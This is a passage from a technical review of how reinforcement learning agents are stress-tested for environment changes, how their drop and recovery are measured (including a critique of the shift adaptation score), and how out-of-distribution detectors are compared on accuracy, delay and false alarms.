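A search that selects only for low returns will also find tasks that no policy could complete. If the search is allowed to put a wall across the corridor between doors 5 and 6, no robot can reach door 9, and we learn nothing about the policy from the failure.

Evaluators can rule out many such cases when they define the allowed changes. Pang and colleagues kept the first stretch of BipedalWalker's ground flat and put a flat section between obstacles. They also capped the speed of aircraft and used the driving simulator's own check to reject invalid scenes. Wang and Liu required that the altered kitchen be reachable through normal play, which is stricter in one way because it excludes new kinds of object. But a reachable state can still be unsolvable, as when a robot is at the bottom of a stairwell. Relay tests have the same problem, so they use only states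 from which another agent went on to do well.

Kang and colleagues apply a similar check, counting a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeds from the same start. This is good evidence that the task was possible, provided the second policy gets no extra information and did not succeed by luck. The check may leave out some avoidable crashes, because both policies can fail from a start that is solvable. On the driving task, even the second policy failed in 2.5% of random scenes.

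A reference policy also helps with changes that make a task harder without making it impossible. Suppose the robot earns 1 point on a very slippery floor, where the reference earns 2, and 3 points on a lightly polished floor, where the reference earns 9. A search for the robot's lowest return would select the slippery floor, even though the robot has far more room to improve on the polished one. Searching for the largest gap between the robot's return and the reference's would select the polished floor instead.

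Limits on the size of the changes keep the search close to conditions that might occur. Someone has to choose those limits, though, and widening them can lower the worst-case return but never raise it. In RRLS, one of Ant's front legs can weigh up to 3.0, which is 75 times its normal 0.04. A policy that fails at that weight may still be adequate for any Ant that someone would build. Schott and colleagues plotted the loss against ε, and such a curve lets readers judge the policy at any size of change they consider plausible.

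### When the search finds nothing

A crash that passes these checks proves that the policy has a fault under the tested conditions. Finding no crash proves much less, because the search covers only the changes that the evaluator allowed. MDPFuzz, for example, alters only starting states, so it would never produce a pipe that bursts halfway through a delivery. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that MDPFuzz cannot find every crash.

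Searches also miss failures within the allowed set. Kang and colleagues' methods found crashes from starting states that hardly overlapped, so each method missed many that another found. Uesato and colleagues' search depends on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its earlier versions. If training removed the old faults and introduced a new one, the failure predictor could direct the search towards the old faults instead of the new one.

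A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate, because the runs it selects are not a random sample. After 1,000 random runs without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3% under the conditions sampled, but the same calculation doesn't work for 1,000 runs chosen by a search. Uesato and colleagues correct for the selection by weighting each failure. If their method tests a start 100 times as often as it occurs in normal use, a failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as every start that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected, but it can be far too low in a single test if the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous start as safe.

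For small problems, an evaluator can check a search method against a map of where failures occur. Mazouni and Gotlieb made one for Lunar Lander, a task in which a policy lands a spacecraft and only two numbers vary between starts. They tested 4 million evenly spaced starts and found that about 0.5% led to failure, with the failures concentrated in certain regions. A good search should have focused on those regions, but both versions of MDPFuzz did no better than random testing. Making such a map isn't feasible for the driving simulator, because 66 numbers describe each start.

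## Measuring the drop, the recovery and the detection of change

After finding a harmful change, an evaluator still has to measure how the agent responds to it, and an average return is a poor summary of that response. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three imaginary agents that all have an average return of 10 in an environment that gets steadily worse. The first agent's return never declines, the second's declines slowly, and the third's starts highest and finishes lowest. Anyone who planned to keep using an agent would choose the first, but could not distinguish it from the others by average return.

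For a sudden change, an evaluator needs to measure at least the immediate drop in performance, the lowest point, the time to recover and the final level. Suppose two delivery robots each deliver 60% of their parcels over the ten days after cleaners polish the floor. One delivers 60% every day, while the other delivers 20% on the first day and improves to 85% by the tenth. A hospital that cannot tolerate a day with very few deliveries would prefer the first robot, but an office that will keep its floor polished for a year would prefer the second.

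### Raw scores and relative loss

A weak agent can have a small relative loss, as DrQ's driving scores showed, and also a small raw loss, because it has little to lose. The table shows three methods on RL-ViGen's simulated walking robot, under the easier of two sets of colour and lighting changes. The scores before the change are again estimates by Wibowo and colleagues.

| Method | Before | After | Raw loss | Relative loss |
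|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 736 | 343 | 393 | 53.4% |
| DrQ-v2 | 830 | 236 | 594 | 71.6% |
| DrQ | 434 | 204 | 230 | 52.9% |

DrQ had the smallest loss by either measure, but also the lowest score after the change. DrQ-v2 lost more than twice as many points and still scored higher in the changed scenes.

A score near zero can also make an agent look insensitive to the strength of a change. On the simulated hand, CURL succeeded in 0.5% of runs with easy colour changes and 0.6% with hard ones. Wibowo and colleagues describe this as persistent poor performance, since its success rate was already close to zero with the easy changes.

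For someone choosing an agent for the changed conditions, the score after the change is a better guide than the relative loss. Relative loss helps show how much of an agent's ability depended on what changed, provided that the agent had real ability to begin with. Publishing the scores from before and after the change lets readers use both measures.

### The shift adaptation score

For agents that keep learning after a change, Wibowo and colleagues combine several measures into a *shift adaptation score* (SAS) between 0 and 1. The evaluator first chooses the lowest and highest possible performance, M_low and M_high, and converts each measurement M to a common scale:

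Z = (M − M_low) / (M_high − M_low)

For a measure such as cost, where lower is better, the scale runs the other way. The evaluator also chooses how many episodes to examine before and after the change, H_pre and H_post, and a recovery target, such as 0.9. If nobody knows when the change happened, the evaluator can look for the point where average performance falls by at least a chosen amount. The score then uses five measurements:

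- Z_pre and Z_post are the average performance before and after the change.
- Z_min is the lowest performance after the change.
- Z_end is the performance at the end of the period examined.
- T_rec is the time from the change until performance reaches the target after its lowest point. It is zero if performance never falls below Z_pre or never falls below the target. If the agent needs to recover but doesn't reach the target, T_rec equals H_post.

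The first step combines the two averages:

Z_final = Z_post − (1 − Z_post)/(2 − Z_post) · (Z_post − Z_pre)

The second step adds the final level and a penalty for slow recovery:

SAS = √(Z_final · Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec/H_post) · (1 − (Z_end − Z_min)) · (1 − Z_end)]

The score does not include the immediate drop from the last measurement before the change to the first one after it. Wibowo and colleagues report that drop separately.

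Suppose an agent averages 0.9 before the change and 0.6 after it, with a lowest point of 0.2 and a final level of 0.8. It never reaches the target of 0.9, so T_rec/H_post is 1. Then

Z_final = 0.6 + (0.4/1.4) × 0.3 ≈ 0.686

SAS = √(0.686 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.741 / 1.08 ≈ 0.686

A second agent behaves identically after the change but averaged 0.6 before it. Its Z_final is 0.6, and its score is √0.48 / 1.08, or about 0.642. The agent whose average dropped by 0.3 therefore scores higher than the one whose average did not drop.

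This happens because Z_final is a weighted average of performance before and after the change. In the example, the earlier performance has a weight of 29%, and this can rise to 50% when later performance is very low. Wibowo and colleagues make this adjustment deliberately and point out that it separates agents that are good throughout from agents that are bad throughout, but Z_post alone would also do that. Counting past performance makes sense in a summary of the whole period. It makes less sense when an owner is choosing an agent for the changed conditions, where the two agents are equally good, and it is misleading in a measure of robustness.

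The penalty has a similar problem. If the first agent's lowest point had been 0.5 instead of 0.2, and its averages and final level had stayed the same, its score would have fallen from 0.686 to 0.650. The score increases with the size of the rebound, and an agent that falls further has more room to rebound. The score is therefore hard to interpret without its inputs, which Wibowo and colleagues recommend publishing alongside it.

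### Five changes in a grid world

Wibowo and colleagues used the score to compare DQN, PPO and A2C, which, like PPO, adjusts its policy directly. The agent moves through a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles, sees only the cells around it and has to reach a target. Each run has 400 episodes. After episode 250, one component changes while the agent keeps learning:

- *Initial state*: the agent starts on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom.
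- *Observation*: the agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions.
- *Policy implementation*: the program rounds the numbers that it uses to choose an action.
- *Dynamics*: the obstacles, which used to stand still, move one cell per step.
- *Reward*: the penalty for each move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, while the penalty for hitting an obstacle and the reward for reaching the target both fall from 10 to 1.

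The table gives the average SAS over five runs, based on the success rate and a recovery target of 0.9.

| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN recovered best from the moving obstacles, which were the worst change for PPO. DQN's success rate averaged 95.8% before the change, fell to 66.0% at its lowest and ended at 91.2%. PPO's fell from 73.4% to 29.2% and ended at 40.4%. This is the largest gap between methods in the table. Many of the smaller gaps mean little, because the five runs varied widely.

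The ranking of changes for DQN depends heavily on the final level. DQN's average success rate was higher after the rounding change (86.7%) than with moving obstacles (80.4%), but after rounding it was falling and ended at 77.2%. If the experiment had stopped earlier, rounding might have scored higher than moving obstacles.

The immediate drop is almost uninformative here because each success rate is an average over the previous 50 episodes, which one new episode can change by at most 2 percentage points. All the immediate drops are therefore 2 points or less, even for the observation change, which later cut DQN's success rate to 16.8%. Measuring the first response properly would require many separate test episodes straight after the change, before the agent learns from it.

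Recovery times can also make weak agents look better than they are. With moving obstacles, PPO recovered in 83.6 episodes on average, compared with 91.0 for DQN, although PPO's final performance was far lower. This is probably because a run counts as needing no recovery if it never falls below its own earlier average, which is easy for a run that was already doing badly.

Finally, PPO was still improving when the change came. Its average success rate rose from 73.4% to 80.7% with rounding, but it was higher still in the runs that had no change, so the rise does not show that rounding helped. DQN's loss is also larger when measured against runs with no change. Its success rate with moving obstacles was 15 points lower than before the change. The averages over all 400 episodes imply that it would have succeeded about 99% of the time without the change, so the moving obstacles lowered its success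 rate by about 19 points.

### Change over many episodes

Fujimoto and colleagues build a comparison with unchanged runs into their method. They run the same trained agents in two groups and introduce a change halfway through for one group only. The effect is a *difference in differences*:

effect = (changed group after − changed group before) − (control group after − control group before)

If the environment is deterministic and the random seeds are the same, these are paired runs like those in LIBERO-MAX, but over many episodes. The groups' scores before the change then cancel, and the effect is the difference between their scores afterwards.

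They also plot the running total of the effect. Suppose one change lowers an agent's score by 5 points per episode for 20 episodes and then has no effect, while another lowers it by 2 points per episode indefinitely. The first total levels off at −100, and the second passes −100 after 50 episodes. If the line levels off, the agent has recovered, and the level shows how many points it lost in total.

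When an evaluator cannot control the timing of changes, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend fitting a trend to the scores and forecasting the next 100 episodes. Each forecast has a 99% prediction interval, a range that should contain a future score 99% of the time. They count one agent as significantly better than another only if its forecast is higher and the two intervals do not overlap.

The two approaches ranked the agents differently in the Atari experiments, which altered the game images to mislead agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the alterations began halfway through and continued, PPO generally lost at least as much as A2C, and much more in Q\*bert and Space Invaders under the strongest alterations. When the alterations came at random, PPO had the higher forecasts, though the difference was significant only in Pong. PPO also scores higher than A2C in all of these games without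 alterations. The two results are compatible because the first concerns how much each agent loses and the second how well it plays overall.

The method can also measure the effect of new teammates. In a simulated power system run by five cooperating agents, replacing one or two of them with agents trained in another group made little difference. Replacing three caused a large drop in performance, and replacing just one with an untrained agent caused a larger drop.

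Fujimoto and colleagues assume that performance was steady before the change, and their method does not yet cover environments with random elements. It also treats each episode as a single point, so it cannot show how an agent recovers within one episode. Its forecasts extend a trend that has already appeared and do not predict the effect of a new kind of change.

### Coping at once and learning later

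NovGrid separates an agent's first response from what it learns afterwards. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, add sudden changes to MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and lava. They use four measures:

- *Resilience* is the old policy's score after the change, with no further learning, minus the score of an agent that acts at random.
- *One-shot adaptive performance* is the score after one episode of experience with the change.
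- *Adaptive efficiency* is the number of steps the agent needs before its performance settles.
- *Asymptotic adaptive performance* is the level at which it settles, again minus the random agent's score.

In their example, a PPO agent learned for 500,000 steps to open a door with one of two keys. The door then accepted only the other key. The agent's resilience was 0.0531, so its old policy did barely better than random play, which earned nothing. After one episode of learning it scored 0.22, and after about 300,000 more steps it settled at about 0.8. An average over the whole period would mix its almost complete initial failure with its later recovery.

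Balloch and colleagues also distinguish changes that make the best solution longer, leave its length unchanged or make it shorter. Any measure based on drops in performance can miss an agent's failure to exploit the last kind. Suppose a door that used to need a key is now unlocked. An agent that still fetches the key earns as much as before, so there is no drop or recovery to measure, but it never benefits from the change. To detect this, the evaluator has to compare the agent with the best solution now available. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024), some agents found a new short cut after lava became safe to cross, while others never did.

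The thesis calculates adaptive efficiency only from runs that settled both before and after the change, which can make an unreliable method look better than it is. If one method settles in one run out of ten, after 100,000 steps, and another settles in all ten after 200,000, the first looks twice as efficient. Wibowo and colleagues avoid this by counting failed runs as taking the full period, although the average then depends on the length the evaluator chose. Balloch also uses a measure that includes runs that fail to settle after the change. It adds the final reward on the old task to the area under the reward curve on the new one, so, as with the SAS, doing well before the change raises an agent's score.

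### Detecting a change

Detecting a change is a separate ability from performing well after it. A detector gives each step an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen step after a change has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal step. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, but lowering the threshold shortens the detection delay and causes more false alarms.

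Two early benchmarks for trained agents appeared in 2021. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered physical properties or corrupted images. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, introduced eight kinds of change at random times in seven simulated tasks, four to the sensors and four to the dynamics, such as wind or stronger gravity. Danesh and Fern avoided changes that made the agent crash at once, because an alarm is useful only if it comes before the crash.

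The detectors learned to predict normal observations and treated large prediction errors as signs of a change. Changed dynamics were harder to detect than faulty sensors, even though they usually hurt performance more. On Lunar Lander, for example, the normal return was 213.5. Faulty sensors lowered it to between 124 and 186, and changed dynamics lowered it to between 81 and 118. The detectors' average AUC was 0.92 for faulty sensors and 0.80 for changed dynamics.

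False alarms occurred at roughly 10% of normal steps. If they were independent, a normal run of 20 steps would have an 88% chance of at least one. Danesh and Fern consider this rate far too high for practical use.

Later work showed that a detector can do well on such tests and still miss a common kind of fault, one that causes similar errors over many steps. Earlier benchmarks often added noise independent from one step to the next, but a smudge on a lens affects many images in a row in much the same way. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) trained agents with independent noise and then made the noise correlated over time, without changing its size.

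PEDM, the strongest earlier detector, uses several neural networks to predict the next state. On the simplest of the new tests, its AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. Nasvytis and colleagues proposed DEXTER, which calculates statistics over the last ten steps, such as how closely each value follows the one before. DEXTER's AUC was 0.89 and 0.83 on two versions of the same test. PEDM was still better at detecting changes that strongly affect a single step. When a strong force acted on a pole-balancing cart, PEDM had an AUC of 1.0, and a version with an alarm rule took 1.1 steps to raise the alarm. DEXTER had an AUC of 0.56, and its alarm version did not detect the force before the run ended.

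### Delay and false alarms

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of change in Lunar Lander. They fitted each detector to 30 normal runs and tested it on 20 altered runs per change. The change always began at step 166 of 500, so the longest possible detection delay was 334 steps. The table shows averages over the nine changes for four of the detectors. The last column gives the share of normal steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the altered steps.

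| Detector | AUC | Delay (steps) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 | 37.8% |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49.2 | 38.4% |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 163.1 | 60.9% |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 145.5 | 80.6% |

Of the eight detectors, PEDM best separated altered steps from normal ones but had the longest delay. Much of that delay comes from its threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set at the highest score PEDM gave any normal step in a separate sample. Most of the other detectors had looser thresholds, so the differences in delay reflect the thresholds as well as the detectors.

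A detector can also have a short delay by luck. In one test, the dynamics changed only when the lander fired its main engine. The cumulative-sum detector raised the earliest alarms, after 145.9 steps on average, but its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The delay is measured to the first alarm after the change, even if the detector would have raised it without the change. Delays are hard to interpret unless the evaluator also counts alarms on normal runs at the same threshold.

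A detector can also appear to detect a change when its scores are only rising over time. Mittag and colleagues tested one that measures how quickly similar paths diverge. Its AUC was 0.90 when they compared steps after the change with steps before it, but the same comparison gave 0.81 in runs with no change, because the detector's scores rise as a landing proceeds. When they compared altered and normal runs at the same step number, the AUC fell to 0.54.

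These results come from one trained policy in one environment. For five of the nine changes, Mittag and colleagues edited recordings of normal runs, so the policy never reacted to the fault. A real faulty sensor would also alter the lander's actions and therefore its path, which could make the fault easier or harder to detect.

### Acting on an alarm

An agent can detect a change and still handle it badly. Suppose the delivery robot detects that the floor is slippery but has never learned to brake on a slippery floor. Detection helps only if the robot has something safer to do, such as stopping or calling a person, and enough time to do it. A detection delay of 272 steps could be longer than the whole delivery. An agent can also cope with a change without detecting it. The plate-reading robot finds door 9 when its runs begin at the lift, even if nothing detects that the starting point has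 changed.

How easy a change is to detect is also a poor guide to how much it matters. New wall paint can trigger an alarm even though the right actions stay the same. In the tests by Danesh and Fern, the changes that hurt the agents' performance most were usually harder to detect.

An alarm may also leave the cause unclear. When one of the lander's engines got stuck, the density detector had the highest AUC because the lander drifted into unusual states. Mittag and colleagues caution that this does not identify the engine as the cause. Strong wind might produce similar states but require a different response. The low value estimates that sometimes preceded falls in relay tests do not identify the cause either.

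False alarms do harm too. Suppose the floor is slippery on 2% of deliveries, and a detector raises an alarm on 90% of those and on 10% of normal ones. In 1,000 deliveries, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. If the robot stops and waits for a person each time, about five stops in six are unnecessary. Stopping is worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct alarm is more than 98/18, or about 5.4, times the harm of a false one.

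An evaluator can measure this trade-off directly by testing the policy, detector and response together, on changed and unchanged runs, and comparing the results with those of the policy alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did part of this in their real-arm tests, because their recovery method combined a detector with a response. The detection benchmarks test only the detector, and Mittag and colleagues say that their results are not a test of a complete real-time response.
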